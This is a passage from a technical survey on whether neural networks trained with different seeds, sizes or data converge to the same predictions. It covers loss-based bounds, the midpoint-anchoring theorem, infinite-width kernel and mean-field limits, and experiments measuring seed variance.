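Smaller models have too much excess loss for the inequality to limit their disagreement, though they may still agree for other reasons. Pythia models with 410 million parameters, which researchers often use to compare seeds, are about 1.3 nats per token above the best estimate of the floor. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*. They say that arguments that compare models with perfect predictions will rarely apply, and they prove bounds that don't require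 near-optimal loss.

### Rare contexts and long texts

Two models with very low average loss can still disagree severely in a few contexts. Suppose both predict perfectly in 99 contexts out of 100. In the remaining one, two tokens are equally likely, but one model gives the first token a probability of 0.995 and the other gives it 0.005. Each model's excess loss is almost 2 nats in that context but only 0.02 nats averaged over all 100. A user who gave both models that context would get confident and opposite answers.

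A model's average excess loss limits how many contexts can have a large excess loss. If the average is 0.02 nats, at most 4% of contexts can have an excess loss of 0.5 nats or more. But the average doesn't show which contexts these are. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models trained with different seeds disagreed more on infrequent tokens at the end of training than at the start, even though their loss on those tokens had fallen.

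Small differences also add up over a text, because the KL divergence over a whole passage is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per token becomes 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. On a typical passage of that length, the model's probability is lower than the true probability by a factor of about 485 million. For two such models, the limit on the distance between their distributions over whole passages already reaches 1 at 25 tokens.

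The two coin models are only 0.198 apart on a single toss, but over 1,000 tosses, one produces about 599 heads and the other about 401. Someone who saw only the number of heads could guess which model had produced the sequence and be wrong less than once in a billion attempts. Differences between real models also accumulate. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte between seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which comes to about 97 bits over their average text of 972 bytes.

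These calculations assume that the text comes from the true distribution. When a model generates its own text, each word it chooses becomes part of the context for the next. Early errors can lead it into contexts that are rare in real text, where its predictions can be poor even if its average loss is low. Two models that choose different words early on will also soon be continuing different passages.

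*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied how such errors build up. In theory, the entropy of a model that starts out accurate can drift away from its log loss by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of tokens generated. In an experiment with 5,000 generated samples per model, log loss on human text stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but the entropy of the models' own text rose. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, entropy rose more slowly for larger models, so scale seems to reduce the drift there, though the improvement was slow to moderate.

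### After post-training

This argument applies to base models, which developers train only to predict text. Most chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers train the model on example answers or reward it for answers that people or automated graders prefer. The aim of post-training is no longer to match the distribution of text, so the entropy of text no longer determines the optimum.

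The new objective may have more than one optimum. Suppose a user asks for the name of a fruit and the grader rewards every correct answer equally. A model that always answers "apple" and one that always answers "pear" both get the highest possible reward, and the total variation distance between them is 1.

Many post-training methods also penalize a model for moving away from its base model. This can restore a unique optimum, where each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. However, two developers with different base models, rewards or penalties would have different optima. Even if all three are the same, loss on web text doesn't measure how close a model is to the optimum.

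Post-training can therefore make a model worse at predicting text without making it worse at its new task. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that every modification of a base model it tested lowered the entropy of the output and raised the log loss. Across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between the two models' predictions, about four times the divergence between the Pythia seeds. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned models were varied, but it suggests that two runs with nearly identical base models could still make very different predictions if their post-training differed.

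## Agreement where a network twice the size would do little better

The limits in the previous section depend on excess loss, which researchers can only estimate. Eaton and colleagues avoid this problem with midpoint anchoring, which compares two models with their average instead of with the Bayes-optimal predictor. This method can show that two networks nearly agree even when both have high loss.

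### Disagreement and the benefit of averaging

Suppose two models each predict a number, and a third model outputs the mean of their predictions. On a given example, let r₁ and r₂ be the errors of the first two models (prediction minus correct answer). The third model's error is (r₁ + r₂)/2. The correct answer cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so the predictions differ by r₁ − r₂. For any two numbers,

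(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − 4[(r₁ + r₂)/2]²

which you can check by expanding both sides. Averaging over the data distribution turns the squared errors into mean squared errors (MSE) and the left side into the expected squared difference between the models, D:

D = 2(MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 MSE of the average)

This midpoint identity is exact for any two functions, whether or not the data are noisy. For example, the two mirror-image one-unit fits to x² each have an error of 0.0722, and their average has an error of 0.0589. The identity gives D = 0.053, which matches the direct calculation.

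The identity also means that averaging the two models' predictions gives an error exactly D/4 below the mean of their individual errors. Researchers have long used this fact to explain why an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, does better than its typical member. Eaton and colleagues instead use it to infer that two models must nearly agree if averaging them would hardly reduce the error.

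### The average of two networks is a larger network

If two networks with n hidden units each receive the same input, halving their outgoing weights and adding the results gives a single network with 2n hidden units that computes their average exactly. The average therefore can't have a lower error than the best network with 2n units.

Let R(n) be the lowest expected error that any ReLU network with up to n hidden units can reach. Suppose that both networks have errors of at most R(n) + ε, where ε allows for imperfect training. Substituting these values into the identity gives the theorem:

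D ≤ 4[R(n) − R(2n) + ε]

If two networks of size n are both almost the best possible for their size, their disagreement is at most about four times R(n) − R(2n), the drop in the lowest achievable loss when the size doubles. The irreducible loss is part of both terms, so it cancels. The bound holds even if the networks differ in seed, wiring or training sample, provided that both are near-best on the same data distribution.

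The same reasoning works for any family of models where averaging two small models gives a larger model in the same family. The networks in the x² example, with every kink at zero, are one such family. Going from one unit to two lowers their best error from 0.0722 to 0.0056, so the limit on D is 0.267, five times the actual value. The limit is loose because the average of the two fits is much worse than the best two-unit network.

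### A calculation with a power law

Suppose a network's excess error is 0.1 and scales as size to the power −0.34. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.34 as the exponent for parameter count in the Chinchilla scaling law. That law describes log loss, so the exponent is only illustrative here. Doubling the size multiplies the excess error by 0.79, reducing it by 0.021. If training is perfect, so that ε is zero, D is at most 0.084.

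If we know only that each network has an excess error of 0.1, the limit on D is much weaker. D could be as large as 0.4, because the two networks' predictions could lie on opposite sides of the optimum.

Eaton and colleagues give 0.05 to 0.5 as the typical range of exponents for large networks. The table shows how the exponent affects the limit.

| Exponent | Limit on D when excess error is 0.1 | Increase in size needed to halve the limit |
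|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.014 | About 1 million times |
| 0.34 | 0.084 | 7.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 4 times |

When the exponent is small, doubling the size barely reduces the error, so the limit is tight at a given error. But increasing the size further does little to tighten it.

The argument also covers networks of different sizes, since the average of networks with n and m units has n + m units. If the exponent is 0.34, D is at most about 0.114 between a network with an excess error of 0.1 and one ten times its size. Under these assumptions, a network's predictions can't change much even when its size increases tenfold.

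### Extending the result to log loss

Eaton and colleagues extend the theorem to models that output several numbers and to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, where μ is positive. The factor of 4 becomes 8/μ, and D becomes the expected squared distance between the two models' outputs. Squared error has μ = 2, which gives the original factor of 4.

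This extension doesn't cover standard language models. They compute probabilities from scores called logits, and log loss is not strongly convex in the logits. Once a model gives the correct token a probability close to 1, its logits can change a lot with almost no effect on the loss.

However, a similar argument works with the pool that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use. Averaging two models' logits gives this pool, so the pool is also a network of twice the size. The spread (the models' average loss minus the pool's loss) therefore can't exceed the gain from doubling plus ε.

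With an excess loss of 0.1 nats and an exponent of 0.34, the limit on the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.021 nats, and the largest possible total variation distance between the two models falls from 0.43 to 0.20. Treating two networks side by side as one wider network is only approximately correct for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because their normalization layers rescale all the activations in a layer together.

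### Are trained networks near-best for their size?

The theorem requires each network to be close to the best one with n units, however those units are connected. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of one fixed architecture, which may be unable to represent that best network. For example, Eaton and colleagues allow connections that run straight from the input to the output. With such a connection, a single ReLU unit can compute |x| − 1/6, because |x| = 2 max(0, x) − x. Each mirror-image fit has the lowest error possible with its own architecture, but that error is 0.067 higher than that of the best one-unit network.

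Restricting the comparison to a single family, such as fully connected networks of a fixed depth, partly solves this problem. A network of width 2n can compute the average of two such networks of width n, so the two networks only need to be near-best for that family. But training still has to find near-best weights. In the x² example, going from two units to four can't improve the best fit, yet the two-unit runs had an average squared difference of 0.0400 because some got stuck on one-sided fits.

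A low training loss doesn't guarantee a small ε either, because the theorem is about expected loss. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes linear predictors that have more weights than training examples. Gradient descent fits noiseless examples perfectly, but some of the randomness in the initial weights remains after training, so the predictors disagree by an amount that depends on the spread of the initial weights.

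Eaton and colleagues suggest choosing a network's size by doubling it until the error on held-out data levels off. This is practical, but it relies on the errors of trained networks, while the theorem uses the lowest possible errors. If training works less well for the larger network, the measured gain from doubling will be too small, and the models will appear to agree more than they do.

An ensemble that averages two networks is itself a network of twice the size. If it beats a single trained network of that size, the single network isn't the best possible for its size.

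Kim and colleagues trained language models on only 200 million tokens, repeating the data several times and carefully tuning the training procedure at each size. Their fitted curves imply that going from 300 million to 600 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.09, while averaging the logits of two 300-million-parameter models lowers it by about 0.13. Using the trained networks' loss curve as R would therefore give an upper bound of 0.09 on the spread, which was actually about 0.13. An ensemble of three of these models had a lower loss than a single model was predicted to approach at infinite size.

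The problem may be less serious when data are plentiful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that had the same total number of parameters and were trained on the same data. Most of the ensembles did worse, so the measured gain from a larger model was usually greater than the spread, as the argument predicts.

However, the spread fell more slowly than the excess loss as the models grew, with fitted exponents of 0.08 to 0.20 for the spread and 0.16 to 0.31 for the excess loss. If both trends continued, the spread would eventually exceed the gain from doubling, and two smaller models combined would beat one larger one. That can't happen while the larger models remain near-best for their size, so either the trends will change or larger models will fall further short of the best possible for their size. In the second case, the theorem would guarantee less and less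 agreement between them.

Results from other kinds of network are mixed. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, compared one wide image classifier with an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones that had the same total number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, the wide network was 80.6% accurate and the ensemble 82.52%. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that ensembles and single networks with the same number of parameters perform about equally well. If the average of two networks has exactly the same squared error as a single network of twice the size, the midpoint identity makes D equal to four times the measured gain, so the error curve would give the actual disagreement rather than only a limit on it.

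### Agreement before a sudden improvement

If the correct answers lie between 0 and 1, the best constant prediction has a squared error of at most 0.25. The error can't fall below zero, so at most 25 doublings can each reduce it by 0.01 or more. At all the remaining doublings, two near-best networks have a D below 0.04, no matter how hard the problem is. Eaton and colleagues also expect most deployed models to be on a flat part of the curve, since developers would otherwise make them larger. That seems optimistic, because developers may stop when a larger model costs too much, even if it would be noticeably better.

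A flat curve also doesn't mean the error is low. Eaton and colleagues illustrate this with stacking, which trains k base models separately and then combines their predictions with linear regression. The limit on disagreement has the same form, with k in place of network size. They prove that the limit's factor of 4 can't be improved in general.

In their example, almost every base model is useless, but occasionally one is perfect. Suppose the chance of a perfect model is 1 in 1,000, and a run's squared error is 0 if it finds a perfect model and 1 if it finds only useless ones.

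| Base models per run | Average error | Average squared difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

With 10 base models, almost every run fails in the same way, so the runs agree. With 693, about half the runs find a perfect model, and disagreement peaks. With 5,000, nearly all the runs agree again, this time on the correct answer. Disagreement is similar in the first and last rows, even though the error is about 150 times higher in the first.

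## Whether an infinitely wide network learns a deterministic function

The midpoint theorem guarantees agreement only between networks that are near-best for their size, and training may not produce such networks. Another approach is to analyze training itself and work out what happens to the learned function as width grows without limit. Whether every seed reaches the same function in that limit depends on how the initial weights and learning rate change with width.

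Seed variance is the variance of a network's output on a fixed input across training runs that differ only in seed. The expected squared difference between the outputs of two such runs is twice the seed variance. The infinitely wide network learns a deterministic function if the seed variance falls to zero at every input as width increases.

### Dividing by √N or by N

If a network has one hidden layer of N units and all its weights are drawn at random with mean zero, its output is a sum of N random terms that largely cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about √N. Dividing by √N keeps the output random at every width, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows, by the central limit theorem. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, which approaches zero by the law of large numbers. For example, the total of 10,000 coin tosses scored +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of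 1 when divided by 100 and 0.01 when divided by 10,000.

The divisor also affects how much each hidden unit's incoming weights change during training. With √N, a gradient step changes these weights by about 1/√N, which changes the unit's contribution to the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N. The N changes push the output in the same direction, so their sum doesn't shrink with width. The network can therefore fit the data while its features (what each hidden unit responds to) stay almost fixed. With N as the divisor, the gradients are smaller, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to N for the output to change at the same speed. Each unit's weights then change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, and the features change too.

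Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this distinction to deeper networks. They considered a broad family of rules for how initial weights and learning rates depend on width. If training under a rule neither diverges nor leaves the network's function unchanged, the rule leads to either a kernel limit, where the features stay fixed, or a feature-learning limit, but never both. The default rule in common software leads to a kernel limit because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable.

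### The neural tangent kernel and what remains of the initial function

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described the kernel limit. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another:

K(x, x′) = Σ [∂f(x)/∂θ] [∂f(x′)/∂θ], summed over all weights θ

In a finite network, this kernel depends on the random weights and changes during training. As width grows under √N scaling, it approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights. In the infinite-width limit, it also stays constant during training.

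With squared error and training until the network fits the data, the learned function is:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y₀)

Here f₀ is the random initial function, y lists the training targets and y₀ lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. The network keeps its initial function and adds a correction that makes it fit the data. Rearranging the formula separates the part that depends on the seed:

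f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y₀]

The term in brackets is the initial function minus the kernel's reconstruction of that function from its values on the training inputs. The reconstruction is exact on those inputs, so all seeds agree there. It usually isn't exact elsewhere, so the seeds differ even at infinite width.

For example, suppose the training set has one input, with a target of 1, and raising the output there by 1 raises the output at another input by 0.5. With one seed, the outputs start at 0.6 on the training input and 0.2 on the other input. Training raises them by 0.4 and 0.2, to 1 and 0.4. With a second seed, they start at −0.4 and 0.1, and training raises them by 1.4 and 0.7, to 1 and 0.8.

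The kernel has a simple formula for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases (the constants that units can add to their weighted sums). In this example, the inputs are points on a circle, the correct output is 1 everywhere, and the initial weights are scaled so that the output has a variance of 1 before training. The table shows the results of training an infinitely wide network on a single example at 0°.

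| Input | Seed variance after training | Output from every seed if the initial function is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the training example) | 0 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Near the training example, networks with different seeds give almost the same output. At 90°, training has removed only 8% of the initial variance. More data reduces the variance, as *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) also points out. With four examples at 90° intervals, the variance at 45° falls from 0.44 to 0.11.

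Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived the mean and variance of the network's outputs at every moment of training. They also proved that, if the learning rate is below a threshold, a network of width N stays within order 1/√N of its linear approximation throughout training. They then trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. On inputs between two training examples, the spread of the networks' outputs closely matched the derived variance.

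Greater width therefore does little to reduce the disagreement that comes from the initial function. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of a circle, and the spread of the learned functions was very similar at both. Finite networks also vary around the linear dynamics, but *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites results showing that this extra variance falls as 1/width.

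### Starting from zero

The leftover randomness disappears if the initial function is zero everywhere. Setting all the weights to zero would achieve this, but then the network couldn't train. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes antisymmetrical initialization, which subtracts the output of an identical copy of the network from the original's output. The two outputs cancel at the start, but training pushes the copies in opposite directions, so the combined network can still learn. The initialization doesn't change the kernel, so in the infinite-width limit every seed learns k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, which gives the last column of the table.

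Zhang and colleagues also proved that a random initial function with mean zero adds to the expected squared error. The extra error is the average error the same kernel would make when reconstructing the initial function from its values on the training inputs. In the kernel limit, a small change to the initialization can therefore determine whether two infinitely wide networks learn the same function.

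This limit poorly describes networks that rely on learned features. When Yang and Hu applied it to Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks scaled to learn features, the city vectors separated more clearly from the state vectors as width increased.

### Why the mean-field limit is deterministic

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks that average their hidden units:

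f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

When training uses one example (x, y) at a time, each unit's weights θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ) change by

2s[y − f(x)] × the gradient of aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) with respect to θᵢ

where s is the step size. The other units affect this update only through their average, f(x). This is why the law of large numbers continues to apply after training begins.

Before training, the units are independent draws from one distribution. If a single unit's output on some input has variance v across random seeds, the average of N units has variance v/N. With v = 1 and 1,000 units, that variance is 0.001.

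Now take one training step. If f(x) were exactly equal to its expected value, every unit would follow the same fixed rule and depend only on its own starting weights. The units would still be independent draws, though from a new distribution, and their average would again have a variance of order 1/N. In fact, f(x) misses its expected value by about 1/√N. This changes all the updates together, but only by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so the next output is also off by about 1/√N. Repeating the argument for a fixed number of steps gives:

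f(x) = f∞(x) + g(x)/√N + smaller terms

The function f∞ is the same for every seed, while g is random, so the variance across seeds is approximately Var[g(x)]/N, which falls to zero as N grows. Two very wide networks still have different individual weights, but the distribution of weights across their units is nearly the same.

Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization (μP) extends this scaling to deeper networks. It lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. In this limit, the initial function is zero, so the network starts without the randomness that remains in the kernel limit.

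In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculated the leading 1/N term in the seed variance for deep networks of width N that learn features. They tracked averages over the units in each layer, such as the average product of the activations for two inputs. These averages change as the network learns, but they approach the same values for every seed as N grows. Stronger feature learning reduced the seed variance in two-layer networks, but in deeper networks it could make the variance of these averages build up from layer to layer.

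Suppose that a finite width N adds 10/N to the seed variance under both kernel and mean-field scaling, and that kernel scaling leaves a further 0.11 even at infinite width, as in the four-example calculation. At a width of 100, the seed variance is 0.21 under kernel scaling and 0.10 under mean-field scaling. At a width of 10,000, the values are 0.111 and 0.001.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) followed networks with widths from 64 to 65,536 for a few training steps and compared 100 seeds with their infinite-width limits. Each limit started from the same function as its finite network, so the comparison excluded initial disagreement. Networks approached their limits under all three scalings tested, and those using μP stayed closest. However, the gap varied a lot between seeds, so a single pair of runs may give a poor estimate of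 the seed variance.

### Training time, data and data order

The 1/N argument holds the number of training steps fixed as width grows. Small differences can grow during training, and the error bound that Mei and colleagues proved grows exponentially with training time. If a difference doubled every 100 steps, it would be 1,024 times larger after 1,000 steps. The seed variance would grow by the square of that, so offsetting the growth would take about a million times as many units. This is a pessimistic case, because training can also shrink differences. However, newer work such as *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) still assumes a fixed training time.

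The training data also have to stay the same, because different training sets generally lead to different limiting functions. Lee and colleagues found that finite networks moved further from their infinite-width description as the dataset grew, although greater width could compensate. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) also keep the dataset fixed while width goes to infinity. They contrast this with theories in which width and data grow in proportion, where the variance depends on the ratio between them, so doubling both may not halve the variance.

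The learned function can depend on the random order of the training data, even at infinite width. Suppose each training step moves an infinitely wide network's output on some input halfway to the target, and two noisy examples of that input have targets of 0 and 1. Starting from 0, the output ends at 0.5 if the network trains on the 0 first, but at 0.25 if it trains on the 1 first. *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) shows that SGD on a wide linear network approaches the same algorithm run on an infinitely wide one. That limit is deterministic for a given sequence of examples, but two seeds can shuffle the data into different sequences.

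Mei and colleagues analyzed a version of SGD that adds independent noise to each weight at every step. The limit was still deterministic because the noise averages out across units. A training example changes all the units at once, so its effect doesn't average out in the same way.

Smaller steps can reduce the effect of data order, because each example then changes the network less and training averages over many examples. In Mei and colleagues' theorem, the main error term depends on the larger of 1/N and the step size, where N is the width. With a step size of 0.001, increasing the width beyond about 1,000 units therefore hardly improves the guarantee. In the kernel limit, data order also stops mattering if training continues until the network fits every example exactly, because the network can reach only one such function from a given starting point.

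### Growing depth and attention heads

If depth grows along with width, randomness can accumulate from layer to layer. In a plain ReLU network whose initial weights keep the average squared length of the activation vector constant, each layer multiplies that squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N, where N is the width. After L layers, the product of these factors has variance (1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 1. With 1,000 units per layer, the variance is about 0.05 for 10 layers and 146 for 1,000 layers. Doubling both the width and depth of the deeper network leaves the variance almost unchanged.

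The ratio of depth to width therefore matters more than width alone. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) describes Boris Hanin's result that this ratio determines the size of the corrections to the infinite-width limit. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) reviews cases where the distribution of untrained networks approaches a different, non-Gaussian limit for each ratio. It calls the joint limit of width and depth largely open. The tangent kernel can also be random in such limits, so starting from a zero function wouldn't necessarily make the learned function deterministic.

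Residual networks can avoid this accumulation because each layer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it. If the changes are small enough that each of L layers contributes a variance of order 1/(LN), the total is of order 1/N at any depth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that trained networks of this type have a deterministic limit, and that the limit is the same whether width or depth goes to infinity first. The result covers only linear networks, so it doesn't settle the question for transformers.

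A transformer can also be widened in different ways, including by adding heads to its attention layers. Each head computes scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. If the layer averages the heads' outputs, the law of large numbers can apply to heads as their number grows, just as it does to hidden units.

If the number of attention heads stays fixed and each head gets larger, whether the network learns a deterministic function depends on how the attention scores are scaled. Each score is a sum of products over the head's d dimensions. The usual division by √d leaves the initial scores random at any size, and a fixed number of heads can't average out that randomness. Dividing by d instead makes the initial scores approach zero as d grows. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, kept the number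 of heads fixed when they tested wide transformers, so their results don't cover a growing number of heads.

### Agreement on a biased function

Seed variance is only part of a network's error. The shared bias is the gap between the average output over seeds and the Bayes-optimal output. On any input,

expected squared distance from the optimum = seed variance + (shared bias)²

In the circle example, training on one point gives an average output of 0.16 at 90°, where the correct answer is 1, so the squared bias is 0.71. With a random initial function, the variance between seeds adds 0.92, for an expected squared error of 1.63. An initial function of zero removes the variance but leaves the bias. Every seed then gives the same wrong answer, and an uncertainty estimate based on the spread between seeds would be zero.

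With four training examples, the output at 45° is 0.88 from every seed that starts at zero, so more data reduces the bias in this example. More data can't always do this, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms can compute only the sum of a linear function and a function that takes the same value at opposite points of the circle. If the target is cos 3θ, where θ is the angle, the best such function is zero everywhere. With infinite width and infinite data, every seed would then output zero everywhere, which is no better than having learned nothing. Adding bias terms to the hidden units would fix this.

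Learning features can reduce the shared bias. Lauditi and colleagues showed that infinitely wide feature-learning networks trained with weight decay learn a deterministic function, which can be written in terms of a kernel adapted to the data. On standard datasets, the adapted kernels had lower test loss than the fixed kernels. But they still depend on a finite training set, so the limit isn't generally the Bayes-optimal function.

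Even with unlimited data, a deterministic limit can be far from the best function the network can represent. Mei and colleagues trained networks of 800 units to distinguish two groups of points with the same center but different spreads. With an unusual activation function that falls before it rises, training reached a low loss from one scale of initial weights and a high loss from another. The infinite-width equations predicted both outcomes, so the failure was reproducible and did not depend on a particular random seed.

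SGD with added noise and weight decay provably brings a wide enough network close to the lowest possible regularized loss, which includes the weight-decay penalty. The required training time doesn't depend on the number of units, but it can grow exponentially with the number of weights in each unit.

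## Measured differences between training runs as networks widen

For networks that learn features, theory predicts that variance across random seeds falls roughly as 1/width if training time stays fixed. Experiments show this at practical widths, but in some cases variance first rises with size.

### What comparing two runs measures

With squared error, as in the circle example, the average excess error is the squared shared bias plus the seed variance. The expected squared difference between two runs is twice the seed variance, since the shared bias is the same in both runs and cancels. Suppose a narrow network has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02, and a wider one has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03. Widening the network lowers the excess error from 0.10 to 0.05 but raises the expected squared difference between runs from 0.04 to 0.06.

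Averaging K independent runs separates the shared bias from the variance, because the average has the same shared bias as a single run but only 1/K of the variance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer image classifier that was about 90% accurate. Two single networks gave different labels to 10.7% of test images, while two ensembles of twenty networks differed on only 2.0%. The gains from successive doublings imply that an ensemble of eight was about 93% accurate, and going from ten networks to twenty added only 0.2 percentage points. The ensembles were therefore wrong much more often than they disagreed, so most of the remaining errors were common to all of them.

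### Variance from the seed and from the training sample

In 1992, Geman and colleagues claimed that bias falls and variance rises as a neural network gains hidden units, and this became the textbook view. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, pointed out that the 1992 experiments on neural networks didn't actually support the claim. They then measured variance in modern networks and split it into two parts:

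total variance = seed variance, averaged over training sets + variance of the seed-averaged output over training sets

The second part is sampling variance. It would remain even if a researcher averaged infinitely many seeds on each training set.

To estimate both parts of the variance, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, using ten training sets and ten seeds for each. The networks had one hidden layer and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the variance due to the seed fell with width once the networks had more than enough parameters to fit the data. The variance due to the training sample rose slowly and then leveled off, so it made up most of the total in the widest networks. Two wide networks trained on the same examples would therefore agree much more closely than two trained on different samples from the same distribution.

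Total variance also fell with width when the training set had only 100 handwritten digits, although here Neal and colleagues had to tune the step size separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, the bias did not fall steadily. In another test, they fitted 100 networks at each of several widths to 80 noisy points from a sine wave. The learned curves varied widely with 15 hidden units and became more alike with 1,000 and then 10,000. Adding layers instead of units did not produce the same trend.

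### Wide networks trained on fresh data

These networks were shallow and saw the same examples many times. Vyas and colleagues tested deeper networks under μP, the scaling that lets features change at any width, and mostly avoided repeating data. They compared the loss and the networks' outputs on individual test inputs. The table shows the widths beyond which widening the networks further changed their behavior little.

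| Dataset | Network | Training | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (5 million small images) | ResNet-18, an image classifier | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes with heavy augmentation | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | One pass | 4,000 |

Networks in practical use often have widths in this range. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

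Vyas and colleagues used the widest trained network as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit. On each test input, they measured how far a narrower network's logit for the correct answer was from the widest network's. The distance shrank steadily as width grew. Some of this decrease could have occurred because the narrower networks were getting closer in width to the widest one, but the logits of networks at successive widths also grew closer together.

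The variance from initialization was inversely proportional to width, as theory predicts. All the runs used the same batches in the same order, so this result doesn't include the effect of data order.

The experiments also show that low variance between seeds isn't enough to make narrow networks match wide ones. Averaging many narrow networks removes nearly all of their seed variance, but on each task the average still had a higher loss than a single wide network. At narrow widths, this remaining gap was much larger than the variance, and it was larger on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues call it the bias of narrower width. This bias is measured relative to the infinite-width network, which may itself differ from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

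They traced this gap to learning speed in a simplified model where the features hardly change. Such a network learns some components of the target quickly and others slowly. Narrowing the network barely changed these speeds, but it put more of the target into the slow components. Suppose a wide network has 10% of its target in slow components and every narrow network has 30%. If training stops before the networks learn any slow components, all the narrow networks are missing a similar 30%, and averaging them can't restore it. The kernels of trained ResNets showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-5M.

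On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, with wider networks keeping pace for longer. A width large enough for a short run may therefore be too small for a long one. After two passes through ImageNet or one through Wikitext-103, the gap between a network's loss and the infinite-width value shrank as a power of width. The exponent depended on the task and was far from the 1 that the simplest finite-width theory predicts. Vyas and colleagues stress that their results apply when training time is fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer.

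Consistency also depends on using μP. Under the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel, image classifiers of the same widths did not behave consistently, and wider ones learned more slowly. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate changes with width, and the widest transformers failed to learn properly when a single learning rate was used for all widths. An experiment without μP could therefore show less agreement between larger networks just because the learning rate no longer suits them.

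### Repeated data and noisy labels

Vyas and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M. Even at the largest widths, the bias and variance of the training loss did not vanish, though both approached zero on test images. The training losses were so close to zero that the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, which makes small absolute differences look large.

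Noisy labels caused a more serious problem. With 50,000 images, half of them mislabeled, variance was much higher, and some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. A wrong label gives the network something arbitrary to memorize, and different runs can memorize it in ways that affect nearby inputs differently.

### Why variance can peak before it falls

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network can only just fit its training data. Near this size, small differences between seeds can have very large effects.

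Suppose a network has two hidden units with fixed incoming weights and must output 1 on one training input and −1 on another. The first unit's activation is 1 on both inputs. The second unit's activation is 1 on the first input and 1.1 on the second. The only outgoing weights that fit are 21 and −20. On a new input where the activations are 1 and 0.5, the network outputs 11. If a different seed changes the 1.1 to 0.9, the weights must be −19 and 20, and the output on the new input is −9. Both runs fit the training data perfectly, but they rely on large weights that cancel only on the training inputs.

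With only one unit, the network couldn't fit both examples, and its best weight would be close to zero. With a third unit whose activations are 1 and −1, the network could fit both examples by giving that unit a weight of 1 and the others zero. Gradient descent starting from zero outgoing weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so extra units make the extreme solutions unnecessary.

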